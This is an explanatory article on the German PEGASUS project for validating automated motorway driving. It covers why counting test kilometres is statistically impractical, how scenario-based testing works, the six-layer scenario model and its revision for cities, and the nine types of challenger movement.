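# The PEGASUS scenario database and the six-layer model for validating automated driving

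## Why did PEGASUS test scenarios instead of counting kilometres?

PEGASUS was a German research project on how to show that a car that drives itself on the motorway is safe enough to sell. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019, ending six months later than planned. Its seventeen partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Most of the others were small firms that make simulation software or measuring equipment. The project took about 149 person-years and cost 34.5 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid 16.3 million, according to *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, a summary by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt),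 an associated partner.

Carmakers already had prototypes that could drive themselves, but they had no accepted way to prove that the prototypes were safe. PEGASUS therefore asked what level of performance people should expect of an automated vehicle and how to verify that the vehicle reaches it consistently. The gap had practical consequences for Audi, which introduced a traffic-jam pilot in its A8 in autumn 2017, the first system of its kind on the market. Two years later the approval procedure was still running and customers could not use the function, according to Continental Teves' *Schlussbericht PEGASUS* (2019), the supplier's final report on the project.

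### The highway chauffeur

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a period without a human watching the road. Driver assistance in ordinary cars may steer and brake, but the human remains responsible throughout. PEGASUS dealt with Level 3 of the driving automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At this level, the system drives and the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. *PEGASUS Method* (2019), the project's own account, attributes the difficulty to this transfer of responsibility from driver to machine.

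The transfer matters for testing because the older methods rely on the driver. A carmaker that tests a lane-keeping assistant only has to show that a person can stay in control while the assistant works, or regain control when it fails. The carmaker then takes the driving licence as good evidence that the person can cope with everything else on the road. At Level 3, testers can't rely on the driver in this way while the system is driving and the human is reading.

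An early specification of the PEGASUS test system relied on a rain sensor, or on the driver switching on the windscreen wipers, to detect a wet road. Speh, Brade and colleagues explain in *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report, that the partners dropped this idea because an inattentive driver will not switch on the wipers and the rain sensor alone was not reliable enough. In the revised specification, the car received road-weather information by radio instead.

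The partners worked everything out on a single example, an automated driving system called the highway chauffeur. It drives on motorways, or on roads built like them, at 0 to 130 km/h, by day and night and in normal weather. It follows other cars through stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes, overtakes, and brakes or swerves in an emergency. The driver must stay belted in the driver's seat and fit to drive. When the system prompts the driver to take over, it allows some time before the driver becomes responsible again. If the driver does nothing, the system attempts an emergency stop.

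An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design it. The chauffeur's ODD excludes much of what happens on a real motorway. The chauffeur does not join or leave the motorway, and its ODD also excludes roadworks, toll stations, trailers, very slippery surfaces and very poor visibility. Continental Teves adds wrong-way drivers, emergency vehicles, directions from police officers, and lane changes in extremely dense traffic to these exclusions. Some limits never applied to human drivers, such as dirt over the sensors or the loss of the network connection.

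Such exclusions reduce the testing problem by less than one might think, because somebody must still test the approach to every excluded condition. The chauffeur does not have to drive through roadworks, for example, but it must detect them early enough for a person reading a book to put it down and take the wheel.

### Where the 6.14 billion kilometres come from

Testing an automated car by driving it and counting crashes would take 6.14 billion kilometres, according to *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a conference talk on the project by TÜV SÜD's Steininger (2019). The estimate is based on an average of 614 million kilometres driven between fatal accidents on German motorways, and on a target of showing with 95 per cent confidence that the car has half the risk of human drivers.

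Human drivers are the benchmark here for a political reason as well as a practical one. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that such systems are defensible if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. It said that in that case, some unavoidable risk does not rule out introducing them.

But why ten times the distance between crashes, and not two or fifty? The factor comes from a calculation by engineers at Darmstadt. Fatal crashes are rare and roughly independent of one another, so the number that occur over a long test follows a Poisson distribution:

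P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

Here k is the number of fatal crashes during the test, and λ, the expected number, is the test distance divided by the car's average distance between fatal crashes. A car as dangerous as a human driver, tested over 614 million kilometres, has λ = 1 and a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a fatal crash. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that a car is safer than a human driver.

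To rule out luck, the engineers asked how long a test must be for a car no safer than a human driver to have only a 5 per cent chance of doing as well as the test car. If the test car has no fatal crashes, the test must cover about three times the average distance between fatal crashes for human drivers, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. If it has five, the test must be about 10.5 times that average distance. A car as safe as a human driver would have 10.5 fatal crashes on average in a test of that length, and five or fewer in only 5 per cent of such tests.

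The choice of test also depends on how likely a good car is to pass. A car that is only slightly better than a human will almost always fail the short test, which requires three intervals without a fatal crash. The engineers therefore also calculated how much better than a human a car must be to have an even chance of passing. The formula gives the following results for zero to five crashes.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Distance needed, in human intervals | Distance on German motorways | True safety needed for an even chance of passing |
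|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 billion km | 4.3 times human |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.9 billion km | 2.8 times human |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 billion km | 2.4 times human |
| 3 | 7.8 | 4.8 billion km | 2.1 times human |
| 4 | 9.2 | 5.6 billion km | 2.0 times human |
| 5 | 10.5 | 6.5 billion km | 1.9 times human |

The factor of ten comes from rounding the bottom row, in which a car about twice as safe as a human driver has five fatal crashes in about ten intervals. The rounding makes the test slightly less strict, because over exactly ten intervals a car only as safe as a human driver has five or fewer fatal crashes 6.7 per cent of the time, more than the 5 per cent allowed.

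The derivation also shows that Steininger's wording overstates what the test would prove. Five fatal crashes in 6.14 billion kilometres would suggest that the car has half the human risk. But they would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the car has at most 10.5 expected crashes over that distance, or one per 584 million kilometres, which is roughly the human rate. The doubled safety is an assumption needed to give the car a fair chance of passing, and the test would prove only that the car is about as safe as a human driver. Proving half the human risk with five crashes would take almost 13 billion kilometres.

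A manufacturer would also want a better than even chance of passing. For a car twice as safe as a human driver to have an 80 per cent chance, the test would have to run for nearly 12 billion kilometres.

Other publications give different totals, mostly because they use different starting intervals. *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS-Methode*, an introduction to the method by Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich from the University of Stuttgart, gives 6.22 billion kilometres. An earlier interval of 662 million kilometres leads to 6.62 billion. The total changes because the number of motorway deaths varies from year to year.

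The choice of road affects the test distance far more. In 2012 the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving on all roads, or one every 210 million kilometres. Multiplying that interval by ten gives a test of 2.1 billion kilometres. A figure of 200 to 250 million kilometres is therefore most likely the interval between fatal accidents on all German roads, before the multiplication. Safer roads require longer tests because the human record is harder to beat, so this method makes safety hardest to prove on motorways, even though they are the easiest roads to build an automated car for.

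The distance a test needs depends most on the severity of the accidents it counts. On German motorways in 2013, an accident with injuries happened about every 12.4 million kilometres, so a test that counted injuries instead of deaths would need only some 130 million. That is still a lot of driving, and it would not measure the rate of fatal accidents. An automated car might have fewer minor collisions than human drivers but more severe ones, and a count of injury accidents could miss this.

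Göhner and colleagues describe their 6.22 billion kilometres as the distance needed to encounter every possible scenario once, but their calculation doesn't support that. It counts crashes, not the scenarios the car encountered. A car could drive the whole distance without encountering a type of accident that kills someone the following year.

### Why nobody would drive them

A hundred test cars driving at 100 km/h, day and night, would need seventy years to cover 6.14 billion kilometres. By comparison, Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres before releasing one generation of its E-Class. If the car is as safe as its makers hope, the test would also have to include about five fatal crashes. Using safety drivers would make the crash count unreliable, because whenever a driver intervenes, nobody learns whether the car would have crashed.

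A manufacturer could in principle buy more test cars, but that would not solve the problem of software updates. The Poisson calculation assumes that the same car, with the same crash rate λ, drives every kilometre. If engineers change the software after four billion kilometres, the new version's λ is unknown, and the old record counts for it only if somebody can show that the change made no difference to safety. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, so a manufacturer that fixed a fault found during the test would lose its proof.

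Traffic also changes during a test that runs for seventy years, or even seven. Continental Teves mentions LED headlights, electric bicycles and hoverboards, which were once new on or near the road and had shapes and reflections that no earlier test had included.

There were two other ways to test an ADS. Carmakers usually test driver assistance one function at a time. For example, they write down what the emergency brake must do, then check that it does it. Göhner and colleagues object that an ADS meets too many different situations for anyone to write such a list. The other method, which they associate with Tesla, is to install the system in customers' cars, where it makes decisions in the background without controlling the car. This collects an enormous number of kilometres cheaply, but it fails in the most interesting cases, when the software would have done something different from the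 driver. The other cars reacted to the driver, and nobody can tell how they would have reacted to the software.

### What scenarios offer, and what they give up

Most kilometres on a motorway are uneventful. When Mercedes tested an emergency brake assistant, its cars drove 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres between activations of the system's first stage. If engineers can pick out the few seconds in which something might go wrong, they can test those scenarios thousands of times on a computer, vary them, and skip the rest. According to Göhner and colleagues, scenario-based testing discards stretches without significant events, duplicates, and harmless cases, such as a faster car that pulls in ahead and drives away. It then concentrates on situations near the limit of what the system can handle, which a random drive may never include.

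A software change is much less disruptive under this scheme because a computer can repeat the same scenarios overnight. Daimler's testing manager for the project said in TaaS News' *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project* that only simulations with carefully chosen parameters could reduce the road kilometres to a realistic number.

By testing scenarios, the engineers lose the comparison with human drivers in crashes per kilometre. Speh and colleagues acknowledge that the partners discussed several ways of expressing the chauffeur's safety as one number, some based on accident statistics, and eventually realised that none would work. Nobody could guarantee that the set of scenarios was complete or say how often a given concrete scenario occurs. Without both a complete set and those frequencies, engineers cannot convert a pass rate over scenarios into accidents over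 a distance.

Their way of breaking up the probability of an accident makes the trouble easier to see. In slightly tidied notation:

P(accident) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(a critical situation ends in an accident)

Scenario tests measure how the car responds once it is in a critical situation, so they estimate only the last factor. The other two depend on how the car drives the rest of the time. If the chauffeur keeps the legal distance to the car in front more strictly than people do, other drivers will pull into the gap more often. Recordings of human traffic would therefore underestimate how many cut-ins it will face. Human drivers, on the other hand, prevent many critical situations by looking ahead, and no statistics exist on the crashes they avoid this way.

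The project's members did not claim that scenarios could simply replace kilometres. Steininger said that valid statistical proof of the safety target is impossible before a system goes on sale. Continental Teves likewise concluded that neither method can provide that proof, because nobody can drive enough kilometres and every test case and simulator simplifies reality. The company wanted manufacturers to plan the market launch as part of development, since a fleet of sold cars can supply the missing distance. Even that evidence takes time to settle the question. In January 2026, Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, still considered the comparison open for the driverless taxis then carrying passengers in American cities.

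Scenario testing is better understood as an affordable way to find out where a system fails. Whether it can also support a claim that the system is safe enough depends on how well the scenarios represent real traffic.

### The five elements of the method

The finished method has twenty steps, which Göhner and colleagues group into five elements. Scenario identification draws on recordings (accident databases, test drives and simulator studies) and on knowledge such as laws, standards and expert judgement. Requirements definition runs in parallel and sets out what the car must achieve, based on the same laws and standards and on measurements of how well people cope with critical situations. The database then puts the scenarios into a common format with six descriptive layers, converts recordings into general scenario types, and attaches a pass criterion to each type. In the assessment, testers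 run the scenarios in simulation first, repeat the failures and narrow passes on a proving ground, and drive on public roads mainly to look for surprises. They check whether the car kept a proper distance, avoided collisions, and reduced the severity of those it could not avoid. The safety argument links each test result to the safety goal it supports, so that readers can trace any claim back to its evidence.

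The partners treated the chauffeur as a black box throughout, examining how the car behaved but not its internal design. This allows competing manufacturers to use the same tests, but a passed test gives no information about why the car passed.

### One traffic jam at three levels

In this work, a scene describes the road, the weather, and the position and speed of every vehicle at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the events that lead from one to the next. For example, a car approaching the end of a traffic jam is a scenario, and the moment when it is 200 metres away is one scene in it.

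Engineers need to discuss scenarios at different levels of detail, and PEGASUS used three. A functional scenario is described in words, without numbers. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, with a probability distribution where the data allow. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. PEGASUS and Steininger both explained the levels using the same example of a traffic jam.

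At the functional level, the jam takes place on a three-lane motorway, in a curve with a signposted limit of 100 km/h. It is summer and raining. The subject vehicle (the car under test, which many sources call the ego vehicle) approaches in the middle lane while the jam ahead moves slowly. This description is easy to understand and discuss, but a computer can't run it. The logical scenario replaces the words with ten ranges of values, and the concrete scenario uses one value from each.

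| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2 to 4 m | 3 m |
| Curve radius | 0.6 to 0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| Position of the traffic sign | 0 to 200 m | 150 m |
| Position of the end of the jam | 10 to 200 m | 40 m |
| Speed of the jam | 0 to 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Distance of the subject vehicle | 50 to 300 m | 200 m |
| Speed of the subject vehicle | 80 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
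| Temperature | 10 to 40 °C | 20 °C |
| Size of the raindrops | 20 to 100 µm | 30 µm |
| Rainfall | 0.1 to 10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

The concrete example is easy to handle. If the subject vehicle's distance means its gap to the end of the jam, the car starts 200 metres away and closes that gap at 70 km/h. Constant braking of just under 1 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, and a passenger might not notice it.

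At other points in the same ranges, braking alone cannot prevent a crash. At 130 km/h, a car 50 metres from a stationary jam would reach it in 1.4 seconds. To stop in time, it would need to brake at 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. The specification allows for such cases by requiring the chauffeur to handle emergencies that a human could handle in a similar way, and to limit the damage where an accident is unavoidable. A logical scenario therefore contains both trivial and impossible cases, and the informative tests lie along the border between them. Steininger describes finding that border as one of the main purposes of simulation.

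Ten ranges are also too many to search exhaustively. With only five values for each quantity, this one jam yields 9.8 million concrete scenarios. With ten values each it yields ten billion, which would take more than 300 years to simulate at one per second. Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run, but the ranges alone don't show that light rain is more common than heavy rain, or that a car doing 130 km/h in a 100 km/h zone has probably only just passed the sign. Spreading the runs evenly across the ranges will reveal which combinations are dangerous, but not how much danger the car will meet on the road. To estimate that, testers need probability distributions for the logical scenario, which have to come from recordings of real traffic.

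## What does each of the six layers describe?

Every source of traffic recordings describes roads and vehicles in its own way. Engineers can count how often something happens across all the sources only if everything is sorted into the same categories. PEGASUS used the six-layer model (6LM) for this, which divides a scenario into road, roadside, temporary changes, moving objects, environment and digital information.

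The ten quantities of the traffic-jam example already follow such an order. In a 2018 presentation, PEGASUS grouped the lane width, curve radius and traffic sign under the road, the positions and speeds of the jam and the subject vehicle under moving objects, and the temperature, raindrops and rainfall under the environment. It listed nothing under stationary objects. The model still had five layers then, and engineers moved things between layers several times before and after the presentation.

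### From four layers to six

The layers come from the Technical University of Braunschweig. *Effiziente systematische Testgenerierung für Fahrerassistenzsysteme in virtuellen Umgebungen* (Schuldt, Saust and colleagues, 2013) proposed testing driver assistance with virtual scenarios generated by a systematic procedure. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues later revised the model. Their *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic and Environment* (2020) credits the 2013 work with the first layered description of a traffic environment.

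In his 2017 dissertation, Schuldt refined the scheme into four layers. The first described the base road network, including its markings. The second adapted that network to a particular situation and included signs, guardrails, buildings, street lamps and roadworks. The third described the vehicles and other actors, and the fourth described the weather and other environmental conditions. A layer could influence only those ranked below it.

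Schuldt's second layer included both things that stay in place for decades and things that can be gone overnight. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, divided it because they wanted to create scenes automatically. They had tried this before, by combining database entries, for an unmanned protective vehicle that drives on the hard shoulder of motorways. Many of the resulting scenes were physically impossible or unreasonable because the database didn't specify which entries could sensibly be combined. For instance, separate speed limits for individual motorway lanes require at least three lanes in each direction, but a program without that rule can put them on a road with two.

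Bagschik and colleagues therefore gave traffic rules their own layer, above the layout of the road. In this second layer, signs and markings were classified under the rule they express, such as a speed limit or a ban on overtaking. The third layer covered roadworks and other temporary changes that lasted no more than one day. Anything that lasted longer counted as infrastructure. The fourth layer covered vehicles and all other objects that were not part of the traffic infrastructure, whether or not they could move, and the fifth covered the weather.

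Bock and colleagues added the sixth layer, digital information, in 2018 as part of the work on PEGASUS. It covers digital maps and V2X communication, the messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. Testers need this layer for systems such as the highway chauffeur, which received information about wet roads by radio after the partners gave up on the rain sensor. The water belongs to layer 5 and the radio message to layer 6, so a tester can combine a wet road with a message that the road is dry.

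### The PEGASUS layers and their file formats

Zlocki (2019) gave examples for every layer in *Data driven Safety Assurance for Automated Driving*, a talk from fka, the Aachen company behind the PEGASUS database. Layer 1 describes the physical road, including its geometry and the unevenness of its surface. Layer 2 covers road furniture and the rules about where and how to drive. It includes signs, guardrails, lane markings, the raised dots that separate lanes in some countries, and police instructions. Layer 3 covers temporary things that reduce the space for driving, such as roadworks, lost cargo, fallen trees and dead animals.

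Layer 4 contains the vehicles and pedestrians that move relative to the subject vehicle, and how their movements depend on each other. PEGASUS developed a separate scheme for classifying these movements by the collision they could cause. Layer 5 consists of light, rain, snow, fog and temperature. Layer 6 contains digital information. Zlocki included the availability and quality of this information as well as its content, so a missing map or a late message about a traffic signal belongs in this layer.

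A simulator needs all of this information in files, and three open formats each hold part of it. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) summarise them in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*. OpenDRIVE describes the road network, including its lanes and signals. OpenCRG, short for "curved regular grid", records the profile of the road surface. OpenSCENARIO describes the order in which several vehicles act, for example during an overtaking manoeuvre. It does not include a driver model or advanced vehicle dynamics, so the simulator has to add them.

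ASAM, the standards body that now maintains all three formats, intends OpenSCENARIO mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios with complex manoeuvres. During PEGASUS, OpenSCENARIO still belonged to VIRES, a simulation company and project partner. The project defined several of the format's first use cases, according to prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*.

Layers 1 to 3 contain nothing that changes during a scenario, so OpenDRIVE and OpenCRG can describe them. OpenSCENARIO describes what changes over time, from layer 4 upwards. Engineers can therefore build one road file for a place and reuse it with all the traffic they record there. Layer 6 fits this division least well, because OpenSCENARIO is built around manoeuvres, and a false radio message about a braking car is harder to represent that way than the braking itself.

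### The revision for city streets

PEGASUS dealt only with motorways, where little stands beside the road. A successor project, VVM, dealt with automated driving in cities, and Scholtes and colleagues revised the model for it in a 2021 paper in *IEEE Access*. They also wanted to resolve contradictions between the published versions of the model, which arose because earlier authors had moved things between layers and renamed the layers.

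Layer 1 now contains the road network and all permanent objects that guide traffic. It groups markings, signs and traffic lights with the road geometry because together they determine where and how people can drive. The layer also includes the surface material, potholes, manhole covers and speed bumps.

Layer 2 contains roadside structures, which are permanent objects that usually stand beside the road. These include buildings, trees, fences, street lamps, bus shelters, bridges and tunnels. Signs and guardrails shared a layer in PEGASUS, but the revision separates them because signs guide traffic, while guardrails only catch vehicles that are leaving the road.

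Layer 3 still contains temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2, but under stricter conditions. It can include only new or altered examples of the kinds of object already in those layers, such as an extra sign or a yellow line at roadworks. Everything in it must also stay the same for the whole scenario.

The revision drops the one-day limit, under which almost any motorway roadworks would count as permanent. Scholtes and colleagues looked for a better limit in German regulations and found several different ones. The roadworks guidelines treat anything from one day upwards as long-term, a handbook on road markings has a category for temporary markings that stay longer than 180 days, and a temporary building needs a special permit after three months in one place. Scholtes and colleagues suggest three months as a guide for roadside structures but advise users to decide case by case. Deciding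 case by case is sensible for a single project, but two databases may then use different limits.

Layer 4, formerly "movable objects", is now called "dynamic objects". It covers anything that moves or could move, and anything whose state visibly changes during the scenario. Layer 5 has the same content as before, but its new name is closer to the one used in work on operational design domains. It includes both daylight and artificial light.

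The model divides traffic lights between two layers. The post with its lamps is a permanent object in layer 1, but the change from red to green belongs to layer 6, as does the display on switchable motorway signs. Scholtes and colleagues reason that a controller encodes these states as digital information, whether or not it transmits them by radio. They considered layer 5, since a traffic light also illuminates its surroundings, but judged its effect on the rules of the road to be much greater. By contrast, a street lamp's light belongs to layer 5 and its post to layer 2.

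| Layer | PEGASUS version | Revision for cities | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Street: geometry, topology, surface | Road network and traffic guidance objects | Gains markings, signs and traffic lights |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure: signs, markings, guardrails | Roadside structures: buildings, plants, street lamps, guardrails | Loses everything that guides traffic and gains the urban roadside |
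| 3 | Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Same name | Contents must be constant throughout the scenario and of a kind found in layers 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Movable objects, with their manoeuvres and interactions | Dynamic objects | Gains visible changes of state, and describes only physical behaviour |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Environmental conditions | Same content in more detail |
| 6 | Digital information: maps, V2X | Digital information: V2X, mobile network coverage, signal states | Gains the states of traffic lights and switchable signs |

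### Rules for assigning an object

Scholtes and colleagues give eight guidelines for sorting information into the layers, and the first four concern time. Layers 1 to 3 describe space only. Layer 3 covers changes that happened before the scenario began and last until it ends. A change that an observer could see happening belongs in layer 4 or above, and so does any object with a property that may vary during the scenario, even if its size and colour stay the same.

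The traffic light seems to break this last rule, since its colour varies and yet it is in layer 1. Treating it as two things, a fixed post and a controller, resolves the conflict. The fifth guideline permits this, because the properties of one object may belong to different layers as long as each property belongs to only one. In doubtful cases, users should choose the layer whose description fits best and where the property has the most influence. This is the weakest of the rules, because Scholtes and colleagues want a neutral description that does not anticipate what an object will do in the scenario, and it is hard to judge a property's influence without thinking about what the object does.

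The remaining guidelines are easier to apply. Users may add a short annotation where a full description would be pointless, such as noting that a bush is swaying without giving the path of every leaf. They must check that a property that looks universal is the same for everyone. Any layer can influence any other, so Schuldt's one-way rule no longer applies. For example, dense traffic (layer 4) can lead the authorities to open the hard shoulder, which affects the road (layer 1), and users record the change in layer 3.

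### Five hard cases

Lane markings have moved between layers more often than anything else. Schuldt put them in layer 1. Bagschik and colleagues included them in their definition of layer 1, but put the solid and dashed lines in layer 2 in their example of a two-lane motorway. Within PEGASUS, some members counted markings as part of the road in layer 1, while Zlocki listed them in layer 2. Either placement makes sense, since markings are painted on the road surface and also show where vehicles are allowed to drive.

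The revision puts permanent markings in layer 1, but their visibility can belong in another layer. If snow covers a line for the whole scenario, that fact belongs in layer 3, but if falling snow gradually hides the line, the change belongs in layer 4. The layer therefore depends partly on when the recording starts, and the same snow on the same street may be classified differently in a recording that begins ten minutes later.

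Lost cargo is harder to classify. Zlocki put it in layer 3 with roadworks and fallen trees. Under the revision, a crate tumbling off a lorry must be in layer 4 because it is moving, but it is less clear where a crate belongs once it has come to rest. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls and layer 3 once it lies on the road, which suggests layer 3 for the crate as well. However, layer 3 includes only kinds of object that already exist in layers 1 and 2, and crates are not among them. A drinks can lying on the road counts as a layer 4 object even if it never moves. A crate is more like the can than the tree, so layer 4 is probably the better choice. Scholtes and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they mention lost cargo only as something that may cover a road marking.

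A parked car belongs in layer 4 although it stands still throughout the scenario, because it could move. The same applies to an excavator at a building site, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a dustbin put out for collection. Zlocki's wording would make this less clear, because parked cars and lamp posts both move relative to a subject vehicle that drives past them.

The model puts the asphalt of a wet road in layer 1 and the water on it in layer 5. Bagschik and colleagues had also attached a friction coefficient to the lanes in layer 1 and let rain alter it. Scholtes and colleagues exclude the coefficient because it also depends on the tyre, so two cars on the same wet asphalt can have different values. Users have to calculate it for the car they are interested in.

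The last case is a police officer directing traffic. PEGASUS could largely ignore it because the highway chauffeur was not designed to follow police directions, but a car in a city will encounter it. Zlocki put police instructions in layer 2 because they are rules. The revision classifies the officer as a pedestrian in layer 4, with an optional annotation that he or she is on duty. The officer's authority is therefore recorded only if someone adds the annotation, whereas the model takes the meaning of a traffic light giving the same order from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals.

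### What a misplaced object costs a database

Suppose two carmakers each contribute 40 cases of lost cargo to a shared database, and one files them in layer 3 and the other in layer 4. An engineer who searches only layer 3 will find 40 cases and conclude that lost cargo is half as common as it is. If one of the carmakers files its cases in both layers, adding up the two layers gives 120 cases instead of 80. Either mistake distorts the estimate of exposure, meaning how often a scenario occurs in real traffic, and any risk estimate that uses it.

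*Hi-Drive Driving Scenario Concept* (Sonntag, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes how to organise the data of Hi-Drive, a large European trial of automated cars. It defines scenario types in layer 4 alone and makes them mutually exclusive, because the evaluation would process a stretch of driving twice if it belonged to two types, which would distort the results. It uses the other layers as tags, which may overlap, since a tunnel can also contain a curve or roadworks. Within a single category, such as the type of junction, only one tag can apply at a time.

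Assigning the same property to two layers also causes trouble when a computer generates new scenarios by combining the layers. If layers 1 and 5 both record whether the road is wet or dry, two of the four possible combinations are contradictory. Bagschik and colleagues had found this kind of nonsense in their scenes for the hard shoulder.

Putting an object in the wrong layer can remove an obstacle from a test. Scholtes and colleagues want engineers to be able to switch layers off. Path-planning software, for instance, needs the road, the traffic guidance and the dynamic objects, but not roadside structures or weather. If someone has classified a parked van as a roadside structure, it will be missing from that test, and the software will pass even if it drives through the van's position.

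Apart from such cases, consistency between people matters more than which layer they choose. How well the guidelines achieve this is unknown, because Scholtes and colleagues tested them on only one recording, which they sorted themselves. A stronger test would have several people sort the same recordings separately and compare the results.

### One junction in six layers

The recording shows an ordinary urban junction where four streets meet. It comes from inD, a collection of drone videos of German junctions that gives the path of every road user to within about 10 centimetres.

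Layer 1 contains the course of the four streets and their pavements, and the surface with its irregularities. It also contains the stop lines, a pedestrian crossing, the markings for parking spaces and keep-out areas, and some traffic signs that are hardly visible from above. Layer 2 contains the buildings, the street lamps next to the crossing, the plants, the fountains and the bicycle stands. Layer 3 is empty because there are no temporary changes.

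Everything that happens in the video is in layer 4. This includes four vehicles on the street, others parked beside it, some cyclists riding, and a group of four pedestrians using the crossing. The bicycles in the stands are also in layer 4, but the stands are in layer 2. For layer 5, the video shows a dry road, no rain or fog, and shadows, which are part of the lighting conditions. Layer 6 contains no signal states because the junction has no traffic lights or switchable signs. The junction also has no V2X equipment, and as far as Scholtes and colleagues know, neither do the vehicles.

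The description has gaps that are easy to miss. A drone can establish that there are no roadworks, but it can't measure mobile network coverage, so that part of layer 6 is blank. The wind and temperature in layer 5 are unknown for the same reason. A database has to store "none" and "not recorded" as different values. Otherwise a search for junctions without mobile coverage will also return every junction where nobody measured it.

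If the drone returns a week later, only layers 3 to 6 need a new description. If builders have arrived, their temporary signs, traffic lights and markings go into layer 3, and their excavator goes into layer 4.

### What the model leaves out

Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what is physically observable, excluding goals, values and norms. The model therefore includes a flashing indicator or a V2X message that announces a left turn, but not the driver's wish to turn. At a junction where a building hides the indicator from an approaching car, the V2X message in layer 6 may be the only sign of the driver's intention that reaches that car.

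The description must also be the same for every road user, so it excludes anything that depends on one vehicle's point of view. The model does not record whether a lorry hides a cyclist from the subject vehicle, although engineers can calculate this from the positions in layer 4. It also omits the subject vehicle's sensors and software. PEGASUS was less strict. Zlocki described layer 5 in terms of the weather's effect on system performance, and layer 6 in terms of the information that reaches the subject vehicle.

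The omission is serious for sensor testing. Scholtes and colleagues accept that machine perception may need additions to the model, because reflections, dirt and the material of every surface in view then matter, and some of these cannot be described independently of the vehicle. The highway chauffeur's limits included loss of the network connection, and layer 6 can describe poor network coverage, but they also included dirt over the sensors, which has no place in the model.

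Sonntag and colleagues found other gaps when they used the model for Hi-Drive. They had to add tags for driving on the left or right, for information about the driver, and for whether a recording was part of a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which an automated car brings itself to safety.

The model also has no layer for danger, because danger depends on which vehicle is being assessed. Layer 4 can record that a car moved into the middle lane at 110 km/h, but whether this forced the subject vehicle to brake depends on that vehicle's position and speed.

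## How are dangerous movements of other vehicles sorted into types?

Most movements of nearby vehicles do not affect the subject vehicle's safety, so PEGASUS needed a rule for picking out those that do. The rule came from RWTH Aachen University and fka. In *A framework for definition of logical scenarios for safety assurance*, Weber, Bock and colleagues (2019) treat a scenario as relevant if another object would hit the subject vehicle unless the subject vehicle departed from its planned course. They call this object the challenger.

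A car that moves into the middle lane at 110 km/h is a challenger to a car coming up behind it at 130 km/h, but not to one travelling at 100 km/h. The challenger need not be at fault. If a driver fails to notice a traffic jam, the last car in the jam is the challenger, although the driver would be to blame for the crash. Weber and colleagues give a heavy piece of cargo as an example of a challenger that is not a vehicle.

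The types depend only on layer 4, even when the cause of the danger belongs to another layer. If a car skids on ice into the subject vehicle's lane, the car's movement determines the type, and the slippery surface is added to the description in layer 5.

### From 24 combinations to nine types

The derivation starts with a subject vehicle that drives straight ahead at constant speed. The type of dangerous movement depends on which part of the subject vehicle the challenger would hit (the front, the rear or a side) and where the challenger starts. The challenger can start in eight positions: directly ahead, directly behind, level on either side, or on one of the four diagonals.

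Three kinds of impact and eight starting positions give 24 combinations. The catalogue doesn't distinguish left from right, which leaves five positions and fifteen combinations. Several of these end in the same movement. In a front impact, for example, a slower challenger directly ahead doesn't need to move sideways, while one that starts ahead in a neighbouring lane has to move across. From the other three positions, the challenger must first get past the subject vehicle, so it always runs alongside before it crosses in front. These three positions therefore count as one, whether the challenger started level with the subject vehicle or 50 metres behind.

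Rear impacts work the same way in reverse, since a challenger that starts level or ahead must first fall back past the subject vehicle. For a side impact, a challenger directly ahead or behind has to leave the lane before coming alongside, and then follows the same path as one that started diagonally. Each kind of impact therefore has three starting positions, which makes nine types. The names below are translated from the German names in the appendix to *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn* (2022), a later report for BASt by Weber, Eckstein and colleagues.

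| Type | Part of the subject vehicle hit | Where the challenger starts | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Front | Ahead in the same lane | Vehicle ahead |
| B | Front | Ahead in a neighbouring lane | Slow cut-in |
| C | Front | Level or further back | Overtaking cut-in |
| D | Side | Ahead in a neighbouring lane | Slow sideswipe |
| E | Side | Level | Sideswipe |
| F | Side | Behind in a neighbouring lane | Fast sideswipe |
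| G | Rear | Level or further ahead | Rear-ender that falls back |
| H | Rear | Behind in a neighbouring lane | Rear-ender that cuts in |
| I | Rear | Behind in the same lane | Rear-ender |

When there is no challenger, the subject vehicle drives uninfluenced. Zlocki counted this as a tenth case but labelled it a "(non-) Scenario". He also showed type B, under the English name "slower turn into path challenger", running in a simulator and on a test track. The odd wording probably comes from American crash codes, which Weber and colleagues adapted for their English names.

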